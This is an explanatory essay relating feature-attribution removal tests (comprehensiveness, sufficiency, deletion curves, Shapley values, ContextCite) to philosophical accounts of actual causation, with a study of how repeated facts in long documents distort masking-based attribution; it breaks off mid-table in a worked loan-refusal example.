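# Actual causation and feature attribution: judging which inputs drove a model's answer

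## Removal tests and the theory of actual causes

Feature attribution is the attempt to identify which parts of an input led a machine-learning model to a particular answer. A bank may want to know which entries in an application led a model to refuse a loan, and a radiologist may want to know which region of a scan led a model to report a tumour. The usual way to check an attribution is a removal test, in which the tester deletes, masks or replaces the parts in question, runs the model again and records how the answer changes.

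Philosophers used removal tests on a much older problem, deciding what caused a particular event. Courts and accident investigators face the same problem, and they also ask what would have happened without the suspected cause. Philosophers call the cause of a particular event an *actual cause*. They have collected many examples in which the removal test gives the wrong result, and they have written formal definitions to deal with them. The examples are mostly about fires, votes and assassins, but the definitions apply with little change to a model and its input.

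### What an attribution claims

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input with features x1, ..., xd and returns an answer. A feature is any part of the input that someone can change on its own, such as a word, a passage, a region of an image, or an entry in a form. A yes-or-no answer is usually based on a number, such as the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Most tests track this number because it can change even when the answer doesn't.

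An attribution is a claim about one input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents it as a list of d numbers that divides credit or blame for a single prediction among the features. Some methods instead name a set of features, called a rationale, without giving numbers. Researchers often obtain a rationale by keeping the k highest-scoring features.

Sarpong and Commey surveyed 105 works and concluded that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Designers must decide, for instance, what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with. These choices matter in practice. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods applied to the same loan refusal may well rank different inputs first, and someone then has to decide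 which ranking to believe.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against believing an explanation because it makes sense. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and it can easily be one without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a reason that played no part in the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

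Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness altogether, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That leaves the model's own behaviour as evidence, and removal tests are the most direct way to examine it.

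### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

For text, the standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer when it receives the full input x, and let r be the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

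sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score counts in the rationale's favor, because it means the model's confidence fell when those features were removed. Sufficiency is scored in the opposite direction, so a low score means the rationale was enough by itself.

Suppose a model classifies film reviews, and one review reads "slow but moving film". The numbers here are invented.

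| Words the model receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| slow but moving film | 0.90 |
| slow but film | 0.40 |
| slow film | 0.25 |
| slow | 0.15 |
| moving | 0.85 |

An attribution to "moving" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and a sufficiency score of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, both of which are good. Comprehensiveness can also be negative. If the model returned 0.95 for "but moving film", an attribution to "slow" would have a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, because removing "slow" would have raised the model's confidence.

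Both scores depend on how many features go into the rationale. To avoid picking a number, a tester can remove features one after another, starting with the one ranked highest, and plot the probability at each step. This is the deletion curve. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, introduced it for pixels in this form: a good ranking makes the curve drop sharply, so a *small* area under the curve is the desired result. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), one image in the earlier paper lost its label after the removal of only about 4% of its pixels. DeYoung and colleagues work with the area *over* the curve instead, which they compute as an average drop:

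average drop = (1 / (K + 1)) × the sum, for k = 0 to K, of [m(x) − m(x without r(k))]

Here r(k) contains the top-ranked features up to the kth cut-off, and r(0) is empty. Their cut-offs are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes in. In the film review, the drop is 0 before any deletion, then 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75 as "moving", "but" and "film" are deleted in that order, for an average of 0.475. The average height of the curve is 0.425. The two averages add up to the original 0.90, so on a single input the areas over and under the curve carry the same information.

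The first results on ERASER show that one attribution method can be more plausible than another but less faithful. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which govern how strongly the network draws on each word, with LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outcomes. Attention weights agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 would be perfect). But removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention's top words and 0.058 for words ranked at random.

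Researchers still use these scores regularly. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models at the top 10% to 50% of tokens, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports them, with deletion curves, for six models. The second paper describes comprehensiveness as a test for necessary evidence and sufficiency as a test for evidence that is nearly enough on its own.

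A rationale can do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency. Suppose a spam filter gives a message a score of 1 if it contains both a link and the word "prize", and 0 otherwise. If the rationale is the link, its comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible, and its sufficiency score is also 1, the worst possible. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the fact that the current criteria conflict. Removing the link lowers the filter's score by 1, and so does removing "prize", so the two drops add up to 2 even though the original score was only 1. Jacovi and Goldberg had already noticed the assumption at fault here, which is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Heat-map explanations presuppose this, and Jacovi and Goldberg recorded it as something the field relied on, without necessarily endorsing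 it.

### Hume, Lewis and the but-for test

Lawyers use a removal test called the *but-for test*, under which C caused E if E would not have happened but for C. The philosophical version goes back to David Hume, who in 1748 defined a cause as an object followed by another, where similar objects are always followed by similar ones. He then restated this "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

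Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, distinguished regular succession, which concerns what actually happens, from the question of what would have happened without the cause. Philosophers had long avoided such hypothetical questions as too obscure to base a theory on, but Lewis thought they could now support one. On his account, "if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred" is true when E is absent from the possible worlds without C that are most similar to ours. Similarity is vague, and Lewis accepted that this makes causation somewhat vague too.

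A removal test carries out this procedure on a machine. An input that differs from the original in only one feature stands in for the nearest possible world, and the model's new output shows what happens there. The comprehensiveness measure in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is exactly the but-for test applied to a set of words. For a given input, it is 1 if the model's answer changes when the k most important portions are removed, and 0 if it does not. In the film review, with a cut-off of 0.5, "moving" passes the test because removing it lowers the probability to 0.40 and turns the label negative. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that researchers who interpret neural networks by such interventions take the counterfactual theory of causation for granted, often without attending to its known problems.

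Lewis recognized one of those problems from the start. He held that any event that passes the but-for test is a cause, but that an event can fail the test and still be one. For example, C may cause D, and D may cause E, even though something else would have produced E if C had been missing. Lewis therefore defined causation through chains of events, each of which depends on the one before. The but-for test misses causes when two are at work and either would have been enough (overdetermination), or when one produces the effect and so stops another from producing it (preemption).

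### This answer and answers in general

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about types of event, while "David's thirty years of smoking caused David's cancer" is a claim about an actual cause. Lewis restricted his 1973 analysis to particular cases and noted that general claims are ambiguous. "C-events cause E-events" can mean that some C-events cause E-events, that every E-event is caused by a C-event, or that every C-event causes an E-event.

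The difference is easy to miss with models because a tester can average scores over a whole dataset, which turns many particular claims into a general one. A regulator may ask whether postcodes influence a lender's model across all its decisions, while an applicant asks whether a postcode led to their own refusal. The model may rely heavily on postcodes overall and still have refused this applicant because of income alone, so a correct answer to the regulator would mislead the applicant. An attribution, as defined above, is about a single decision, like the applicant's refusal.

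### Structural causal models

Lewis's possible worlds are hard to calculate with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) describes structural causal models as the framework that now dominates the discussion. Such a model has exogenous variables, whose values are set from outside, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that fixes its value given the values of the other variables. A setting of the exogenous variables is called a *context*. If no variable influences itself through a loop, one can solve the equations in order, and each context yields exactly one outcome.

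A forest fire is the usual example. Let L = 1 if lightning strikes, MD = 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match and FF = 1 if the forest burns down, with 0 for the opposite in each case. Suppose the forest is damp enough that it takes both to burn it down. Then

FF = min(L, MD)

and the context settles whether there is lightning and whether the arsonist acts. The equals sign here works like an assignment in a computer program, from right to left. To ask what would have happened without the lightning, one strikes out the equation for L, writes L = 0 in its place, leaves every other equation alone and solves again. Doing the same to FF tells us nothing about L: if firefighters had saved the forest, lightning would still have struck.

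Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008, first published in a journal in 2005) uses equations that hold general causal knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires, to find the cause of a particular event, such as one fire in June. Defining causes with equations that already contain causal knowledge may seem circular, but the paper answers that it never aimed to reduce causation to something else. The result depends on the equations and the choice of variables. If no endogenous variable stands for oxygen, oxygen cannot count as a cause of the fire. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model best represents the situation, where they think it belongs.

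The structural model for a removal test is very small. Each feature is a variable whose value comes from the context, and the only other variable is the answer, given by the equation answer = f(x1, ..., xd), where f stands for the whole network. Researchers can add detail to this model. Mueller treats each internal component of a network as a separate variable, while *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) adds equations that link the features to one another.

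### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Most of what follows uses a simpler version from Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Given a structural model and a context, let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let E be the effect. X = x is an actual cause of E if three conditions hold.

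- **AC1.** X = x and E are both true in the actual situation.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that E becomes false when X changes to x′ and every variable in W stays at its actual value.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both occurred. AC3, the minimality condition, excludes causes with unnecessary parts. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also pass AC2, but AC3 rules out the combination because it includes the sneeze.

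AC2 is the substantive condition. It lets the tester freeze a set W of other variables at their actual values, and only those values, while changing X. When W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, so whatever passes that test on its own is an actual cause. Halpern calls W, with its frozen values and the alternative x′, a *witness*. Strobel and colleagues, who apply the definition to a neural network's predictions, explain that without freezing, another variable might respond to the change in X and compensate for it, hiding X's contribution.

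In the forest fire, the context gives L = 1 and MD = 1, and so FF = 1. To test the lightning:

1. L = 1 and FF = 1 are both true, so AC1 holds.
2. Leave W empty and set L to 0. Then FF = min(0, 1) = 0, so AC2 holds.
3. L is a single variable and has no smaller part that could do the job, so AC3 holds.

The lightning is an actual cause, and by the same steps so is the match. The pair "L = 1 and MD = 1" is not a cause under this definition, because each half already qualifies on its own. The spam filter has the same structure, with the link and the word "prize" in place of the lightning and the match, so each of them is a cause. Since the definition does not divide credit among causes, the puzzle about two losses of 1 from a score of 1 does not arise.

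### What the 2005 definition allows

Halpern and Pearl's earlier version has the same first and third conditions but a less strict second one. This condition divides the endogenous variables into a group W and a group Z, which contains X and the variables through which X acts on the effect. The variables in W may take any values, including ones they did not actually have. Part (a) of the condition requires that some change to X, together with some setting of W, makes E false.

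On its own, that would count far too many things as causes, so part (b) adds a safeguard. With X back at its actual value, E must still hold whichever variables in W take their new values and whichever variables in Z return to their actual values. This ensures that the change to X removed E, and that changing W only revealed E's dependence on X. Halpern's modified version doesn't need this safeguard because it keeps everything in W at its actual value, which makes (b) true automatically.

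The two definitions agree in the forest fire example. With MD in W and held at its actual value of 1, setting L to 0 prevents the fire, which satisfies (a), and setting L back to 1 restores it, which satisfies (b). Halpern proves that any single variable that passes the but-for test is a cause under the 2001, 2005 and 2015 definitions.

The disagreements come from values that never occurred. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. A is at 1 while B and C are at −1, so the lamp is on, and B and C seem clearly responsible while A does not. But if B had been at 1, the lamp would be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0. Because of this hypothetical case, the 2005 definition counts A = 1 as a cause. The modified definition does not, because it requires B to either follow its own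 equation or stay where it is, and both put B at −1.

Both practices appear in current work on classifiers. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, takes a classifier with four binary features that returns 0 for the input (1, 0, 0, 1). Changing the first feature alone changes the label to 1, so it is a but-for cause. Changing the second has no effect, and neither does changing the third and fourth together, but changing all three changes the label. Bertossi therefore counts the second feature as an actual cause, though only in combination with the other two changes. Under Halpern's modified definition, with only the four features and the label as variables, it can at most be *part* of a cause made up of all three. Halpern shows that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a full cause under the older ones, so the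 two verdicts are closer than they look, but the difference still affects what one would tell a user who asks whether the second feature mattered. Halpern sees no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and thinks one can show at most that a definition is useful.

### Rerunning the model

In law and history, nobody can rerun events without the suspected cause, so what would have happened is always partly a guess, and much of the argument about a cause is about missing evidence. A neural network is much easier to test. Mueller describes it as a complete causal graph. The whole computation from input to output is there, and a researcher with access to it can read any intermediate value, change it and run the rest again. Even without that access, a researcher can submit altered inputs as often as they like, and Bertossi notes that actual causes in his sense require only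 the relation between inputs and outputs. A form with 20 yes-or-no entries has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a tester could try them all. With longer inputs the number of runs soon becomes unmanageable, but the limit is computing time, and every run still gives a definite result.

Most of the trouble with removal tests comes from how the tester frames the question. The tester must first decide what counts as removal, because deleting a word leaves a kind of gap that may never have appeared in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. The tester must also choose which alternative to compare the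 answer with, since a feature may explain why a model chose one label over a second but not why it chose that label over a third. Finally, the tester must choose what to hold fixed while a feature changes. If a document states a fact in two sentences, the model may give the same answer when either one is deleted and a different answer only when both are. All three results are reliable, but they do not by themselves settle whether the first sentence was a cause.

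## A fact stated twice in a document

MMLongBench-Doc is a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, with the location of the evidence marked for each answer. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the evidence for the answer, 92%. The figure also appears in the body text of that page, and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34. If a tester covers only the listed chart, a model can still find the figure elsewhere and give the same answer, in which case a removal test scores the chart near zero. Covering any one of the other three places alone would give the same result.

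*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of how often such repetition occurs and how it affects removal tests. If the model draws on more than one statement of the fact, and any one of them would have been enough, the answer is overdetermined.

### How common copies are

Yuan and colleagues divide each question into fact units, the separate facts needed to work out the answer. A question about a ratio has two, the numerator and the denominator. A *copy* is any region of the document that establishes a fact unit by itself but that the benchmark does not list as evidence. A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, such as "fully 92%" for "92%". A loose copy gives the value with a different precision or scope, such as "about a third" for 33%. Two regions that establish the fact only together are not copies, and neither is a pointer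 such as "see page 16".

Claude, Anthropic's language model, did all the annotation under a written protocol. It checked the listed pages, then searched the rest of each document for the same words and numbers. In the main test sample from MMLongBench-Doc, 30 of 154 questions (19.5%) had a strict copy outside the listed evidence. MMDocRAG, the other benchmark in the study, gives a model 15 candidate quotes per question, retrieved for relevance. In 28% of its questions, an unlisted quote supplied a needed fact by itself. Copies were most common in financial reports (54% of questions) and rarest in tutorial slides (4%). In about half of the affected test questions, a copy was in a different medium, typically a sentence restating a value from a chart.

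The true rates are probably higher. Two human reviewers, who did not see Claude's labels, re-annotated 30 questions from each benchmark. In each set, Claude had marked 15 questions as free of copies, and both reviewers found copies in 2 of those 15. Correcting for these misses raises the rates to roughly 30–33% and 34–36%, although 15 questions are too few to estimate a miss rate well.

### Masking one region and masking them all

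For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls whose key wording appeared only in the listed region. Each model received six pages: the listed page, any pages with copies, and other pages that a search ranked as relevant. The researchers masked the listed region, every known instance of the fact, or random lines with the same total area. Three of the models received page images with gray boxes over the masked areas. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, received the text with a marker in place of the masked lines. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly with nothing masked.

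| Model | Facts with copies | Still correct, listed region masked | Still correct, all instances masked | Controls still correct, listed region masked | Answers changed by random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% | 3.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 10.1% |

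Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the listed region was removed but not when every instance was removed. In those cases, testing only one region would suggest that the chart was unnecessary, even though the answer depended on what the chart showed.

The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose the facts for the purpose rather than at random. For GPT-6.1, the 95% interval on the gap between the two masks runs from 23 to 59 points. The researchers also set a validity check in advance, which required that at most 20% of answers survive masking of the listed region among controls that a model could not answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL (14.0%) and Qwen3 (11.6%) passed, but InternVL3 (20.4%) and GPT-6.1 (28.4%) failed, so under the study's own rule the masking is not validated for those two.

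The researchers then read the controls that had survived. Most had survived because the input still contained an undetected copy of the fact, for example in a picture that the text search had missed. This was true of 8 of InternVL3's 11 and 14 of GPT-6.1's 19. An answer supported by such a copy survives both masks, so it can shrink the gap between them but cannot create one. I therefore expect the true effect to be at least as large as the table suggests.

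This problem affects systems that already rely on masking. EVICT, a published method, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if nothing changes. If Qwen2.5-VL had cited the listed region every time, that rule would have withheld 86% of its correct answers to questions with copies. Benchmarks can have the same problem. DocAttriBench identifies its reference evidence by masking parts of a page and filters out ambiguous cases. Of the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it retains 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with them. Evaluations of attribution methods on DocAttriBench therefore include relatively few of the cases where removal tests go wrong.

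### Which copy the model read

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions:

- **Region necessity:** does the answer change when one region is gone?
- **Fact dependence:** does the answer change when every instance of the fact is gone?
- **Source attribution:** which instance did the model read?

Masking the chart on page 7 tests whether that region is necessary, and "unnecessary" is the correct result. That result doesn't show that the model answered without using the document. To find out whether the answer depends on the fact, a tester has to mask all four places where it appears at the same time.

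Neither test shows which instance the model read. Suppose only the chart and one sentence give the figure. One model might read the chart and use the sentence only if the chart is missing, so that the chart preempts the sentence. A second might do the reverse, and a third might read both and average them. All three answer 92 if the chart, the sentence or both are visible, and all three fail if neither is. Masking cannot tell them apart, because they give the same output for every mask and differ only in the computation between input and output.

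A tester could instead change the chart to 80 and leave the sentence at 92. The three models would then answer 80, 92 and 86. This test shows how the models handle a conflict, but the original document contained none. A model might use both sources when they agree and favor one when they don't.

### Whether each copy is a cause

Knowing that the model used both copies would not settle whether each one caused the answer, because philosophers disagree about such cases. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, discusses two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. *Individualists* hold that each throw caused the window to shatter, while *collectivists* hold that only the two throws together did. The but-for test favors collectivism, because the window would still have shattered if either rock had been missing, but not if both had. Individualism follows if a cause is anything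 that guarantees its effect under the laws of nature. David Lewis and J. L. Mackie found intuitions about such cases unclear and chose collectivism for theoretical reasons.

Schaffer gives four arguments for individualism. One is that each throw does everything we expect of a cause. Someone who knows about only one rock can predict and explain the broken window, a harder throw would have broken it more forcefully, and no judge would acquit a vandal because someone else threw a rock too. Another is that a complete physical process runs from each hand to the glass, and many theories use such a process to distinguish real causes from backups.

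The collectivist also has trouble explaining where the pair gets its power. If neither rock does anything, it is hard to see how the two together could break a window. If each contributes some force, that force was enough to break the window on its own. Schaffer also argues that wording affects our intuitions, because we tend to see nine causes in "nine riflemen" and one cause in "one firing squad". An individualist can explain this by our habit of singling out whichever cause is under discussion, but the collectivist has no similar explanation for the intuition that each individual is a cause.

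D. H. Mellor argued for collectivism on the grounds that causes must make their effects more probable. If one rock is already certain to break the window, the other cannot raise the probability. Schaffer replies that this requirement fails in other cases. If a weak thrower goes first and so stops a strong one from throwing, the weak throw lowers the chance of a broken window but may still break it. Louis Loeb thought we need two concepts of causation. If you recall a name just as a friend whispers it, you still count as remembering it, so your memory must be a cause in some sense. But Loeb found it unclear whether either of two simultaneous assassins has killed the victim.

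I think Schaffer's argument from complete processes is the hardest to apply to a model. We know that both rocks reached the glass, but we cannot determine by masking whether both copies contributed to the model's answer. If only one did, the other was a backup and the dispute does not arise.

The two Halpern-Pearl definitions also disagree here. Let C = 1 if the chart is visible, T = 1 if the sentence is visible, and A = 1 if the model answers 92. Either is enough, so

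A = max(C, T)

and in the actual situation all three variables are 1. The 2005 definition lets the tester set T to 0, a value it did not actually have. A then depends on C, since the model fails without the chart and succeeds with it. The chart is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the sentence. The modified definition only allows T to be held at its actual value of 1, where changing C makes no difference. Changing C and T together does make a difference, so the pair is the cause and each copy is only part of it. Halpern sees something to be said for both results. It seems natural to call each one a cause, but the modified definition has the advantage of distinguishing cases where either factor is enough from cases where both are needed.

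Adding detail to the structural model can reverse the result. Suppose we add three variables that record whether the model got its answer from the chart only, from the sentence only, or from both. The first two are actually 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the chart, the answer no longer follows, so the modified definition now counts the chart as a full cause. The same holds for the sentence. But if we add only one variable, for "sentence without chart", the chart is a cause and the sentence is not even part of one. Halpern regards this as a virtue, because the choice of variables expresses what we care about. For a neural network, though, we would want the variables to match what the network does, which again requires knowing which copy it used.

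Copies of a fact may also differ in how strongly they support an answer. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Under the modified definition, if Julie could have given nothing, her dose is a cause and Jane's is no part of any cause. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob survives only if both women act differently, so Jane's dose becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options. Similarly, when one passage weakly supports an answer and another fully supports it, whether the weak passage counts as a cause may depend on whether the tester deletes the strong one or only weakens it.

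### Scoring one copy and the pair

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 with both copies present, 0.94 with either one and 0.10 with neither, and that nothing else in the document matters. The standard scores are then:

| Attribution names | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 |
| Both copies | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |

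A single copy does almost as badly as possible on comprehensiveness and almost as well as possible on sufficiency. The link in the spam filter example had the opposite pattern. The drops from removing each copy alone add up to 0.02, but removing both copies lowers the probability by 0.85.

The chart passes the but-for test if the effect is a probability of exactly 0.95, but by that standard any word that shifted the model's probability in the third decimal place would also be a cause of the answer. Martin Bunzl used a similarly strict standard in 1979 to deny that overdetermination is possible. He argued that with only one rock, the window would have shattered slightly differently, which makes it a different shattering. Schaffer, drawing on Lewis, replies that this standard produces far too many causes. A hound baying in the distance makes a tiny difference to exactly how a murder happens,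 but it does not cause the murder.

### Degree of responsibility and the Shapley value

Classifying something as a cause or not doesn't show how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on the candidate cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. In an 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote for the winner is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that this matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

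The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payoff is the rise in the answer's probability. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the probability when features are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the example above, the chart comes first in half the orders and raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.94. In the other half it comes second and raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.95. Its Shapley value is therefore (0.84 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.425. The sentence has the same value, and the two add up to 0.85.

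As Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, explain, this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the whole payoff.
- Features that play identical roles get equal values.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If the payoff is the sum of two separate payoffs, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the two.

We can compare n copies of one fact with n different facts that are all needed, where n is at least 2. For simplicity, the payoff is 1 if the model can answer and 0 if it can't.

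| Score for each feature | n copies, any one enough | n facts, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when it alone is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/n | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/n | 1/n |

With n copies of a fact, the answer depends on any one copy only after the other n − 1 are removed, so k = n − 1 and each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/n. Its Shapley value is also 1/n, because when the copies are added in random order, only the first raises the payoff, and each is equally likely to be first. If the answer instead requires n different facts, removing any one of them loses the answer, so k = 0 and each fact's degree of responsibility is 1. The Shapley value is still 1/n, because only the last fact added completes the set, and each is equally likely to be last.

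A passage with a Shapley value of 1/4 might therefore be one of four copies, any one of which could be removed without changing the answer, or one of four facts that the answer needs. The degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases, but it can't be used to divide credit among passages. The degrees of four needed facts add up to 4, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not behave like a probability. The two measures agree on copies, but not on redundant inputs in general. In the 11–0 election, each voter's Shapley value is 1/11, while the degree of responsibility is 1/6.

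The right choice depends on the use. Patel and colleagues want AI search engines to pay publishers for their contributions, so it helps if the shares add up to the whole. Their method scores how well each source supports each point in the answer, then computes Shapley values from the scores. If two sources support a point with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, each gets half of the first 0.6 and the stronger source also gets the remaining 0.3, for totals of 0.6 and 0.3. However, the method never reruns the model that wrote the answer, so a source can get credit for supporting a point even if the model didn't use that source.

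### Leave-one-out scores and ContextCite

The most common way to attribute an answer to documents is *leave-one-out*, which removes one passage at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score of passage i = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)

In the example with two copies, each copy scores log(0.95/0.94), or about 0.01. A single copy would have scored log(0.94/0.10), or about 2.24. The same paper adapts leave-one-out to decide whether an answer came from the passages or from training, and attributes it to training if no passage has a positive score. Two perfect copies would both score zero, so this rule could attribute an answer to training when the model had read it in the document.

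*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests how well such scores identify where a claim came from. Across six models, leave-one-out reached an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The paper attributes this to redundant evidence, which lets the model produce the same value from another source or from memory, so removing the source that drove the claim causes only a small drop.

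*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes many passages at once. It reruns the model on random subsets of the passages, keeping each with probability one half, and records the log-odds of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which passages were present, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The weights are the attribution scores. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough. The method is meant to find the sources that led the model to a statement, whether or not they support it, which can expose a passage that the model misread.

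A linear model works well if the effects of passages add up, but copies violate this assumption. In the two-copy example, removing the chart lowers the log-odds by 0.19 if the sentence is present and by 4.95 if it isn't. Ignoring the penalty, the chart's weight is the average of these, 2.57, or about half of what it would get as the only source. With more copies, the shares shrink faster than Shapley values do. Each copy matters only in runs where all the others are missing, so three identical copies get a quarter of the credit each, and the remaining quarter isn't assigned to any of them.

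Yuan and colleagues observed this splitting when they ran ContextCite on Qwen3-4B. The listed region's score averaged 10.1 for facts with copies, compared with 32.8 for controls, while all instances of a copied fact together scored 30.6. The average rank of the best-placed listed region fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The instances together still received most of the credit, but someone who looked only at the top few passages could easily miss it. The rankings changed considerably between 64 and 128 runs, and the researchers draw conclusions only from the averages.

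### Masking whole sets of copies

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) note in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that alternative sources have to be tested by joint interventions. The difficulty is finding the alternatives. They are likely to be present in retrieval systems because retrieved documents often overlap in content, as Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*.

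Yuan and colleagues automate the search. A vision-language model reads the region under test and writes down the fact it contains, along with the key words and numbers. A text search finds other passages that might contain the fact, the same model checks each one, and the tester masks those that do. For the three models in the full comparison, this reduced the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%. Masking all the annotated copies, again in whole blocks of text, reduced it to 20–24%, so the automatic method closed about 78% of the gap. Masking the same amount of unrelated text changed the share by less than 5 points.

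The search still misses many copies. It found 47% of the pages with annotated copies, and 55% after a reviewer added copies that the original annotation had missed. The target was 70%. Skipping the check and masking every block that contains a key word or number lowers survival further, to 8–21%. But a figure such as "41%" can have several unrelated meanings in one document, and this method masks three times the area. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% for the checked version.

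Even a perfect search would find only the copies of a fact that are in the document. A model may also remember the fact from training, and covering part of the document with a gray box does not remove that memory. GPT-6.1 answered 9% of the questions correctly with no document.

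## A loan refused without a credit check

In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe an invented bank, the Old Boys' Club Bank, that refuses all women and checks credit only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is refused, and they ask whether her gender or her credit caused the refusal. Her gender seems the obvious answer, because the bank never checked her credit. We know the bank's whole procedure, so we can compare each test's result with what actually happened. We couldn't do that with the document that stated a fact twice, because nobody knew which copy the model had read.

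### Three tests on Alice's refusal

Let G = 1 if the applicant is male, C = 1 if their credit is good, K = 1 if the bank runs a credit check, F = 1 if the applicant fails it, and L = 1 if the bank grants the loan, with 0 for the opposite in each case. The bank's procedure is then

K = G

F = min(K, 1 − C)

L = min(G, 1 − F)

Alice has G = 0 and C = 0, so K, F and L are all 0.

| Change to Alice's application | Held at its actual value | Result |
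|---|---|---|
| Male | Nothing | Refusal |
| Good credit | Nothing | Refusal |
| Male with good credit | Nothing | Loan |
| Male | F = 0 | Loan |
| Good credit | Any other variables | Refusal |

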